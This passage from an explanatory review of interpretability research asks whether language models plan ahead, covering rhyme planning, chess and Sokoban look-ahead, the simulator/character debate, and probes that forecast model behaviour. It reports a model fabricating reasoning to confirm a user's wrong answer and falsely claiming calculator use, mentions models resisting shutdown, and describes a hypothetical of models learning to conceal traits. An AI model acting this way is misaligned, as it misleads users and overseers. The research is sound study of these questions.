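The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, repeating this at different positions. The model became likely to end on "green" only when they intervened at the line break. In this couplet, the model seems to store its target in one place rather than work it out again from the prompt at each word.

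### How the rest of the line changes

These results establish forward planning, but they concern only the last word. To find out whether the target word also affected the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues traced the features behind "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break also promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

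They also let the model write the whole second line afresh, sampling 500 lines for each intervention.

| Change at the line break | Most common final words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "it" 30%, then many words at about 1% |
| Suppress both and activate "green" | "green" 73%, "sheen" 3%, "red" 2% |

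The new lines differed throughout. One that ended on "green" described the thief as having "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The table also shows that only 22% of ordinary samples ended on "rabbit", so the model had not firmly settled on that word. It apparently represented several candidates at the line break, and the opening words it happened to sample helped determine which one it used. Suppressing "rabbit" nearly eliminated that ending but did not make "habit" more common, although "habit" had taken over when the line already began "His hunger was".

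The experiments on this couplet meet both conditions for planning. The model represents "rabbit" at the line break without any intervention, and when that representation is suppressed, the model writes the word much less often, which shows forward planning. The suppression also changes the words before the rhyme from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which shows backward planning. An improvising model would have begun the line the same way and changed only its ending. These results are compatible with the breadcrumbs hypothesis about how the representation arose, since anticipating "rabbit" also helps the model predict "like".

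To test how general the effect was, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line on the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night" without intervention, "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" activated, and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" activated. The model ended on the chosen word in both cases even though neither word rhymes with "light". One of the successes they list ends on "timid hare", so the 70% may include lines ending on words close in meaning to the target.

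The 70% figure applies only to injected words. The evidence that the model regularly chooses a target word itself is weaker, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that their auxiliary model may have lacked features for some of the planned words.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

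The same study contains a case outside verse. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for floor(5 × cos(23423)), which is five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down to a whole number. The prompt said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4, and asked the model to check by thinking step by step. In its written reasoning, the model put the cosine at about 0.8, multiplied it by 5 to get 4, and confirmed the user's answer. The correct answer is 3, because the cosine is about 0.755.

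Lindsey and colleagues found that the 8 in "0.8" depended on the 4 in the user's message and on the 5 the model was about to multiply by. The model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine value that would lead to the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from "0.8". When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

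The researchers compared this with a problem the model could solve, floor(5 × √0.64). The model took the square root and reached the correct answer, whatever answer the user suggested. When they asked the cosine question without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave −0.8939. They found no sign that the model had actually calculated that number.

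The cosine case is good evidence for backward planning. The number 0.8 appears nowhere in the prompt, and the model got it by working backward from the suggested answer. Earlier experiments with misleading hints had shown that models write reasoning to support a suggested answer. This one identifies the calculation that turned the answer into a supporting step. It is weaker evidence for forward planning, because the user supplied the target.

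Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about what they would find. They also could not explain why the model relied on the user's answer, because their method does not trace how attention selects which information to use.

### Looking ahead in a chess network

Some of the clearest evidence that a network can look ahead within its own activations comes from games, where researchers can determine the best future moves independently and check whether the network represents them. Unlike language models, these networks take in a board position and are trained to choose moves.

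Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but the researchers examined only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Even with a single pass per move, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It keeps a hidden state for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model keeps one for each token.

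The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a smaller, weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only reply by capturing it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook won't land until White's next turn.

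To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle's position that changed the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak network's. They then copied hidden states from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives that move. At layer 10, replacing the state at the later landing square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers expected large effects at the square they had altered and at the landing square of the immediate move. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

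They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the later landing square to the immediate one. An attention head is one of several units in each layer that carry information between positions, and each head in this network has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting the weight for those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

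Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, such as the knight or the rook. The researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the later landing square, so the network could not use them to work out what the piece would do there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

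Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the later landing square $t_3$ from the immediate one $t_1$ (the opponent's reply counts as the second move):

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\big).$$

Here $h_y$ is the hidden state at square $y$, the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$, and the softmax turns the scores for all the squares into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights, so what the probe itself learned cannot explain all of its accuracy.

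Fifteen layers were enough for a move two turns away to influence the present one, so Section 2's argument from fixed computation cannot rule out this kind of look-ahead. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. They also chose puzzles that the network had solved and that were likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the network has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

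Cruz's later paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), reports that the same program's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one sequence of moves, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. If so, a network could find a good line through look-ahead and still play a different move.

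The chess network's developers trained it on the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so it learned to predict the choices of a system that looks ahead. Language models are trained somewhat similarly, since they learn to predict text by people who often planned what they wrote. But Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess, and their result does not show that language models look ahead.

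### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play by trial and error, without being given an explicit model of the game or a search procedure. Its network runs its three layers three times before each move, so it can do more step-by-step computation than a transformer of the same depth can in a single pass.

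Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the eight-by-eight board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto it and from which side. Probes that read the agent's hidden states did far better than probes that read the board directly. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

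The routes also changed as the agent computed. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some puzzles the agent first represented a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the probes became better at predicting its later moves, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

To show that the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size instead. They used 200 levels where the choice was about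 the agent's own path and 200 where it was about the path of a box.

| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors were more successful than the random vectors in every layer. Results for the random vectors varied widely between sets, so some evidently disrupted the short route by chance. The researchers also renewed the "never" signal at every step. The experiment therefore shows that the agent acts on the plan it currently represents, but unlike the couplet experiment, it does not show that one change at the start is enough to redirect everything that follows.

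During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels only once the probes could reliably read its plans. Bush and colleagues take this as further evidence that the agent uses the representations the probes read to plan, although the two abilities could have improved together without one depending on the other.

The Sokoban agent learned by reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about models trained only to predict the next token. It is more relevant to models also trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through post-training, and the couplet study does not determine which stage of training produced its plans.

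### Objections to the couplet study

*What's the plan?* criticises the couplet study for relying on a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Outside researchers cannot inspect the hidden states of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they cannot repeat the experiments. Jim Maar and Denis Paperno, who co-wrote *What's the plan?*, went further in a funding proposal on the website Manifund, writing that Anthropic had provided only "a single piece of evidence for this for a single prompt". This overlooks the test on 25 poems, but the most informative results, on the intermediate words and the position of the plan, do come from a single prompt, the carrot couplet. Tests on open models have since had mixed results. *What's the plan?* reports rhyme planning in many of them, while Nainani and colleagues found improvisation in a small one.

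Another objection is that the features come from an auxiliary model, which Lindsey and colleagues call a replacement model, that reproduces the original's computation imperfectly. The researchers fill the gaps with error terms that they cannot interpret. The replacement model also takes its attention patterns from the original, so it does not explain why a later position attends to the line break. The researchers then simplify the resulting map by hand, grouping features that seem to have related meanings.

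Interventions on the original model partly answer this objection. Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labelled the features before measuring what the interventions did, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But their technique holds some of the early layers fixed at the altered values, which guarantees that certain effects inside the network will match the map. They therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as the switch from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The size of the interventions is still a concern, because a feature at minus ten times its normal value is far outside anything the model would produce on its own.

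Rhyme is also unusually convenient to study. *What's the plan?* notes that general rules predict both where the rhyme word will come and what kind of word it will be. Researchers therefore know that a planned word, if there is one, should rhyme and end the next line, and the line break is an obvious place for the model to store it. In an ordinary paragraph, they would not know which later word, if any, the model was writing towards. If they found no plans in prose, that could be because there were none or because they did not know where to look.

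Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as proof that these mechanisms exist in particular cases and as a biased sample of what the model does. In one case they studied, the same model did not look even one word ahead. They asked it to put together the first letters of the words in "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. The model wrote "BOMB", but they found that it had worked out the letters separately without ever combining them into a representation of the word. It then began to give instructions before it stopped itself.

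## The view that the future represented is a character's, and the reply that it becomes the model's own

Even when a model writes towards a later word, the plan may belong to a character the model is representing rather than to the model itself. A model that represents "rabbit" at the end of a line about a carrot may be predicting the word a poet would have in mind. This would still count as planning, but it would be part of how the model represents a poet. If the prompt had introduced an unskilled poet, the model might have planned a worse rhyme.

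According to the character view, a language model predicts how a text or its speaker will continue, and any future it represents is that of the character it is writing. Critics reply that this describes a model trained only on other people's text. They argue that once a model generates text, its forecasts are about its own behaviour, and that once developers train it on what it has written, training favours making those forecasts about itself.

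### The simulator and its characters

janus set out the character view in *Simulators* (2022), an essay about models such as GPT-3 that developers had trained only to predict text. Its central comparison is with physics. The laws of physics govern both how a person moves and how a rock falls, but they do not share the person's goals. In the same way, a predictive model supplies the rule by which a text continues, and the people in the text are among the things the rule produces. janus calls the model a simulator and the things it produces simulacra. One model can write both a smuggler planning a route and the border guard trying to stop him.

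The essay's general claim, the "prediction orthogonality thesis", is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. The argument is that the people who wrote the training text had incompatible goals and often pursued them badly, and that much of what they wrote, such as the year in a timestamp, serves no one's goal in particular. A model can therefore predict all of this text well without adopting any of the goals.

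The future a model represents may conflict with what its character intends. janus gives the example of an ambitious villain brought down by an oversight, a common pattern in fiction. A model writing the villain's speech may represent his plan, which helps to predict his next words, and also its failure, because such stories usually end that way. "The character's future" is slightly imprecise, since some of what the model represents belongs to an implied author or to the genre.

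*Simulators* also considers whether the model could be an agent whose only goal is to predict text. Such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. janus expects none of this from GPT, because it never generates text during training and so gets no reward for the effects of its output. This part of the argument therefore applies only to models that don't generate text during training.

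The view is still current. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a summary of later work, describes Anthropic's version of it, the persona selection model, as one of the most important concepts for understanding the psychology of language models.

### An assistant with no original

A model writing as Napoleon can draw on plenty of evidence in its training text about what Napoleon was like, but the first AI assistants had no such original. nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this left the assistant's character largely undefined. A reader's summary in *Jan's Shortform* says the network had to predict what a helpful AI assistant would do when its training data contained no such assistant. The only constraints were light ones: the instructions at the start of the conversation and some training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Later models had more to go on because people had by then written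 about the earlier ones.

In a comment under *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that self-reference is another reason an assistant that thinks of itself as a next-token predictor is underdetermined. A model can use what it knows about doctors to predict what a doctor would say, but to predict what this particular predictor would say, it needs to know what it is going to predict. Many answers would be consistent, because whether the model expects a cheerful assistant or a gloomy one, it will write the assistant it expects and so make its prediction correct.

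In nostalgebraist's view, the network is still a simulator and the assistant is a character. But the example makes the boundary between them harder to draw, because only the model's own later output can make its forecast about the assistant wrong, whereas a forecast about Napoleon can be wrong because of something Napoleon did.

In replies to nostalgebraist, Chris Leong points out that there is less of a void now that developers write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Richard Ngo questions whether the problem is special to AI, since people also begin with a thin description of themselves, such as "polite", and work out what it means until it partly explains what they do. If that is right, a self-model may start as a model of a character and become a model of oneself.

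### How a forecast of the text becomes a forecast of the model

Because a model learns from other people's text but generates its own, a forecast of the word $k$ tokens ahead can have two different targets. One is $p_{\text{text}}(x_{n+k}\mid x_{\le n})$, the probability that this word comes next at that distance in human writing, given the text so far. The other is the probability that the model itself will write it:

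$$p_{\theta}(x_{n+k}\mid x_{\le n})=\sum_{x_{n+1},\dots,x_{n+k-1}}\ \prod_{j=1}^{k}p_{\theta}(x_{n+j}\mid x_{<n+j}).$$

The product gives the probability of one particular route to the word, and the sum adds up all the routes.

For the next token, the second target is the model's output, so the model cannot get it wrong. Further ahead, the two targets differ wherever the model does not reproduce human writing perfectly. In a textbook, for example, the correct product usually follows a long multiplication, but a weak model will probably write a wrong number. Pretraining rewards the model for representing what the textbook would contain, but not for representing the particular mistakes it is about to make.

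A model that accurately forecasts the text it will generate is forecasting its own behaviour, but this does not require a self-model. The forecast may be accurate only because the model writes much as people do.

Reinforcement learning changes what is useful for a model to represent. The model writes a whole answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes the choices in high-scoring answers more likely. A good opening is now one that this particular model can follow with a successful answer. For example, a model that often makes mistakes in long proofs will score better if it chooses a short method, even where an expert would choose a long one. Information about its own abilities is therefore more useful to it than information about the expert's.

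Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, make a related argument with the Bellman equation, a standard formula for how much a situation is worth to an agent:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big\{R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

The value of a situation $s$ is the immediate reward $R$ for the best action $a$, plus the value of the situations $s'$ that may follow, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Planning is pointless if the agent's action doesn't affect which situation follows. An agent that can choose the next situation freely does at least as well as one whose next situation depends partly on chance. With a language model, the software adds randomness by sampling tokens, and an unlucky token can lead the answer somewhere the model handles badly. Li and colleagues infer that a model trained to reach goals must keep its future actions largely predictable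 to itself.

Training a model on its own output rewards good answers, and it rewards accurate forecasts only when they help produce good answers. Supporters of the reply sometimes overstate this a little by saying that the training rewards a model for making its forecasts come true. A model could also learn good ways to begin an answer by habit, without representing where they lead, as a chess player may memorise the first moves of a game.

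Each training update also changes the model's behaviour, and so changes what the model would have to predict about itself. *A Case for LLMs as Self Predictors* speculates that this creates a pressure towards an identity that changes slowly, which would keep learning stable.

Defenders of the character view can accept that reinforcement learning matters and still describe it as selecting a character. In a reply to nostalgebraist, the commenter evhub imagines a model with only two personas, a good one and a bad one. Discussion of misbehaving AI in the pretraining text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, a factor of about four. Post-training applies so much more pressure that it would determine which persona appears.

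In the same discussion, David Scott Krueger tentatively suggests that the simulator view may become less accurate over time. A persona might make the model more likely to produce that persona again, or might affect how training changes the model. Personas that did this more effectively would gain influence. A character that shaped the network in this way and appeared in nearly every conversation would be hard to distinguish from the model's self.

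### Acting so that predictions come true

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reach a version of the reply through active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience and cognitive science. According to this theory, a living thing constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error, either by correcting the prediction or by acting to make the input match it. For example, a person who expects to be warm can accept that the room is cold or light a fire.

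The theory has much in common with the simulator view. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* translates between their vocabularies, so that a simulator becomes a generative model and predictive loss becomes prediction error. The two views differ over action. Kulveit and colleagues count every token a model writes to a user as a small action. People publish the model's text, carry out plans it suggests, connect it to other software and pick up ideas from it, and some of the results become training text for later models.

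A shorter loop runs inside each conversation, where the model's output becomes part of its next input. Kulveit and colleagues say that nothing distinguishes this output from other input, and compare the model's situation to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The comparison suits a bare text predictor better than a chatbot, whose software marks which turns belong to the assistant.

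The loop from action back to learning was still mostly open in 2023. Developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and little of what the previous one had done affected it. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), a podcast interview, Kulveit described the loop as not really closed, or at least not really fast. *Predictive Minds* lists three ways in which it might close, from the loosest to the tightest:

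- Text that one model writes ends up in the next model's training data.
- Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- The model learns continuously from its own output and users' responses.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter feedback loops will make models more self-aware. They ask the reader to imagine a person who sees only footage from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure is him. Knowing his hair colour would help, but waving a hand would help far more. A model may likewise learn more about itself by seeing what follows from its output than by reading descriptions of language models. This is a good reason to expect feedback to help with self-models, but it doesn't show that the resulting knowledge would guide what a model writes.

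Kulveit and colleagues also predict that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. This does not follow from prediction alone. If a model's output enters the next model's training data, the new model learns to predict those data as they are. Training does not reward the earlier output for having made the data more predictable, so janus's objection still holds. A drive to change the world would need another source, such as training that scores the consequences of what a model writes. Reinforcement learning can do that, but Kulveit and colleagues count it as only a minimal closing of the loop, because what the model does after release still doesn't affect its training.

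### Beliefs about later versions of the model

Training data also contain predictions about language models, such as the claim that they will transform the economy by 2030. A model that recognised itself in these passages could form beliefs about its own future years ahead. It might repeat those beliefs to users, whose published conversations could then pass them on to the next model. Kulveit and colleagues add the condition that successive models must be similar and capable enough to identify with one another.

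In another reply to nostalgebraist, janus describes how such a belief could go wrong, using the example of Sydney, the persona that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot notorious. If models trained on text about Sydney tend to slip into the same role, and developers respond by penalising every mention of it, the models might learn to hide what they know. Their successors could come to believe that all assistants are secretly like Sydney and have learned to conceal it. janus would rather train a model to acknowledge Sydney's influence and see itself as a different system.

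The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a belief about oneself could affect later behaviour. Still, any reader of the same text could form that belief, and it gives the model no privileged access to its own workings. It also differs from a hidden state that anticipates the model's next paragraph.

### Predicting against acting

Li and colleagues looked for the effects of training models to act by comparing base models, which only predict text, with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method scores answers using people's preferences between them. The base models came from two openly available families, Llama 2 and OLMo.

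The tuned models had become worse than their base models at predicting text. Li and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the true next token a higher probability, on nine collections that included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, recent news, instructions and chat transcripts. The tuned models did worse on every collection, even on chat transcripts like those they had learned to imitate. Further training on texts from the same collections' training sets did not remove the difference.

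Overconfidence alone does not explain this, because the tuned models also became worse at ranking the possible words. To check the ranking, Li and colleagues had Llama 2 guess the final word of story passages and counted how many wrong words it ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.62 before tuning to 9.99 after it for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

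The tuned models, however, predicted their own text better than the base models predicted theirs. When a tuned model continued its own text, it gave the token it ranked most likely an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human writing, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did, so they were not more confident on all text.

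Among other things, janus would have expected an agent that valued prediction to write text that is easier to predict, but had ruled this out for models that never generate text in training. The tuned models had generated text in training, but they may have become predictable without valuing predictability, because people preferred a certain standard type of answer.

To study longer answers, Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. Tuned models usually produce less varied text, so some repetition between their answers would be expected. The researchers therefore restricted the base models more tightly to their most probable tokens, until both kinds of model produced a similar variety of short sequences. In the 70-billion-parameter models, about 44% of four-token sequences were unique in the tuned model and 49% in the base model.

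Long sequences still recurred much more often in the tuned models' answers. For a given prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of their answers on average, almost twice the base models' rate. The most common 25-token sequence, roughly the length of a sentence, appeared in about a quarter of them.

The researchers then aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare proteins and DNA. They looked for passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers, and called them anchor spans. When they asked a tuned model about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the same anchor spans appeared in the same order in nearly all its answers, with different text between them. The base model's answers did not share a sequence like this. Overlap between the tuned models' answers was highest near the beginning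 and the end.

Li and colleagues interpret the anchor spans as an implicit blueprint, similar to an outline, that keeps a long answer on course. This is plausible, particularly where answers diverge and then come together again. But the same pattern could arise without any early representation of the later spans. Each part of a standard answer may just make the next part likely, so that a list of differences leads to a stock conclusion whichever items it contains. Li and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, which would require altering the hidden states near the start of an answer and checking whether a later anchor span disappears and the text leading up to it changes.

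Li and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from layer 28 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The probes predicted tokens one to three places beyond the next one, and were more accurate for the tuned model on its own text than for the base model on its own text. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tuned model's text being more predictable. Three tokens is also too short a range to reveal a blueprint for a whole answer.

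Another result from the probes fits the character view quite well. Probes predicted the tuned model's text from the base model's hidden states better than they predicted the base model's text from the tuned model's hidden states. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning concentrates the model on part of what the base model could already write. They also cite concurrent work by Lake and colleagues, which found that prompting can only partly produce the same narrowing. On this reading, tuning mostly selects a character that was already available. The probe comparison is not decisive, because the base model's text may be harder for any model to predict.

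The study also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Llama 2 Chat, one of the tuned models, first had supervised training on example answers, and some of the standard phrasing may come from that stage. The traces of self-monitoring that appeared in Claude's hidden states after post-training raise the same problem. The Sokoban agent did acquire its plans through reinforcement learning, but it had no earlier training on human text to compare them with.

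### Separating the character from the network

An experiment can separate the two views only where the character and the network would behave differently. For example, a prompt could introduce a mathematician who never makes mistakes and then pose a multiplication that the model usually gets wrong. If the model represents only the character's future, its hidden states before the answer should indicate that a correct result is coming. If it represents its own future, they should indicate a likely error, even though nothing in the text suggests one.

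Uncertainty about a difficult product would not be enough to show that the model expects its own error, because any predictor may be unsure of the answer. The expectation of an error should disappear when the prompt states that a calculator will fill in the number, but persist when the character in the prompt changes from a mathematician to a novelist or a pirate. It should also weaken if researchers train the network to multiply reliably and leave the prompt unchanged.

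A comment under *the void* gives a less artificial case. Assistants say, in character, that they would not resist being shut down, but models have shown signs of resisting it, which is out of character. Researchers could examine the hidden states just before such an episode to see whether they represent future compliance or future resistance.

The same commenter distinguishes three possibilities for a self-model. It could influence behaviour during a conversation, matter only while training is shaping the model, or have no effect. If researchers changed the representation during a conversation and the model then behaved differently across several characters, that would be evidence for the first possibility. Experiments in which models predict their own answers need a similar follow-up, since a correct prediction does not show that the model uses the prediction.

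The claim about reinforcement learning needs a different comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning, then train a second copy to predict the first copy's final answers in the ordinary way. Both would learn to write as the same character, but only the first would have learned from the consequences of its own choices. If the first copy represented its own later text more accurately, and changing those representations had a greater effect on what it wrote, reinforcement learning would have added something beyond imitation of the character.

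## Whether future text that can be read from hidden states is used by the model

To compare what a model expects of itself with what it expects of a character, researchers need to read those expectations from its hidden states. They can already read words a few tokens ahead and broad properties of a whole answer, such as its length or whether it will be a refusal. They disagree about what a successful reading shows about how the model writes.

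### Four tokens from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and about six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". It predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and they wanted to know whether that state also contains "York" and "City".

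Pal and colleagues first trained linear maps to predict a later token from the hidden state alone. They then ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the hidden state at its last position with the one from "in" in the original text, and looked at what the model predicted next. Nothing in the unrelated prompt concerns New York, so any sign of it in the predictions should come from the transplanted state. In the most successful version, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial vectors, optimised so that the model's predictions after the transplant matched its predictions in the original text.

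This learned prompt recovered the model's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at the best layers. A table of common token pairs predicted the token after next correctly 20.1% of the time. When the last token read was the start of an ordinary lowercase word, the learned prompt found the token after next in 51.9% of cases at layer 14, compared with 20.8% and 26.4% for two kinds of linear map. The later tokens were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the next token in the last layer. Accuracy on multi-token names was similar or slightly lower, so the information wasn't limited to stock names like New York.

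Two features of the design may inflate these figures. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, which favours predictable text. The learned prompt also received the tokens between the transplanted state and the target. To predict "York", for example, the model had both the transplanted state and the word "New", and a full language model can often guess what follows "New" without the transplanted state. The table of token pairs is a poor measure of how often such guesses succeed. A stricter comparison would run the same learned prompt with an uninformative hidden state.

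The transplant still shows more than a linear map does. GPT-J itself turned the state into words, so the information must be in a form that the model's later layers can read. But in the original text, the positions after "in" can attend directly to "Madison Square Garden", so the model may get "York" from there and ignore the state at "in". Hanna and Ameisen group this work with Patchscopes, a decoding technique that another researcher used to read the topic of a coming paragraph. They point out that Pal and colleagues, unlike some later researchers, did not call their finding planning.

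### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead but in less detail. They tried to predict general properties of an answer from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. To label the data, they had each model write its answer, always taking the most probable token, and then recorded six properties from the finished texts:

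- the length of the answer in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- the animal that the model introduced when continuing a children's story
- the option it chose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
- whether the option it chose was correct, which they call answer confidence
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matched the truth

The probes were small neural networks, and the main tests covered four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, each with and without chat training. Dong and colleagues balanced the classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties. The probes did better than guessing on all four classification tasks. Their predictions of length and number of steps also correlated with the true values, more strongly in chat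 models than in base models. Probes trained on one dataset usually performed worse on another but stayed above the baseline.

Making the probes larger stopped improving their predictions at 128 hidden units or fewer, which suggests that the information is fairly easy to extract. But when Dong and colleagues asked chat models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them, the estimates were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true length.

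To enlarge their dataset, Dong and colleagues also cut answers off several tokens before the animal or the chosen option appeared, and used the hidden state at the cut. They therefore trained the probes partly on states from inside the answer, where the text may already have narrowed the possibilities, so the claim that all this can be read before the first word needs qualifying. The choice of training data could also explain a pattern they interpret as three phases of planning. Probe accuracy was high at the beginning of an answer, lower in the middle and high again near the end. A probe trained mainly on states from the two ends might do best there whether or not the model plans in phases.

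### Using forecasts to stop a model early

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, put similar forecasts to practical use. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to write an explanation before answering a question. For example, when asked whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, the model explains that these cells break down bone and then chooses option B. A linear probe predicts the final answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32. If the probe is confident enough, the software returns the probe's prediction and the model writes nothing.

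Ashok and May set the required confidence using questions that they had kept out of the training data. For question $i$, let $\hat p_i$ be the highest probability the probe gives to any answer, $\hat y_i$ that answer, and $y_i$ the answer the model eventually gives. They chose the lowest threshold $q$ for which

$$\frac{\#\{i:\hat p_i\ge q \text{ and } \hat y_i=y_i\}}{\#\{i:\hat p_i\ge q\}}\ \ge\ 0.9 .$$

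So the probe had to match the model on at least 90% of the questions it was confident enough to answer. On all other questions, the model wrote its explanation and answer as usual.

Across 27 datasets, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and fact-checking, this saved an average of 65% of the computation, though only 4.7% on the worst dataset. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 percentage points and rose slightly on average. When the researchers trained and calibrated the probes on datasets other than the one they used for testing, the saving was 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

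They also used probes to forecast other kinds of behaviour. The table's third column gives the proportion of prompts on which the probe was confident enough to make a forecast.

| Forecast | Test prompts | Prompts with a forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or abstain | KnownUnknown, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions | Over 15% | Over 90% |
| Answer or abstain | SelfAware, another such mixture | About 44% | Over 90% |
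| Comply or refuse | WildJailbreak, which mixes harmless and malicious requests | About 83% | Over 90% |
| Correct or incorrect JSON, a structured data format | Three sets of factual questions | Over 8% on two sets, none on the third | At least 84% |

Low confidence was the hardest behaviour to forecast. Ashok and May measured it both by the confidence the model stated and by the probability it assigned to its own words, and the probes typically made a forecast on only about 4% of prompts. The probes were also somewhat less accurate when the model went on to write a longer answer. In a separate test, they barely beat chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly.

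Ashok and May trained classifiers to make the predictions, although the title describes language models as predicting their own behaviour. The experiments show that the hidden states contain enough information for such a forecast, but not that the model makes one.

### What an accurate probe leaves open

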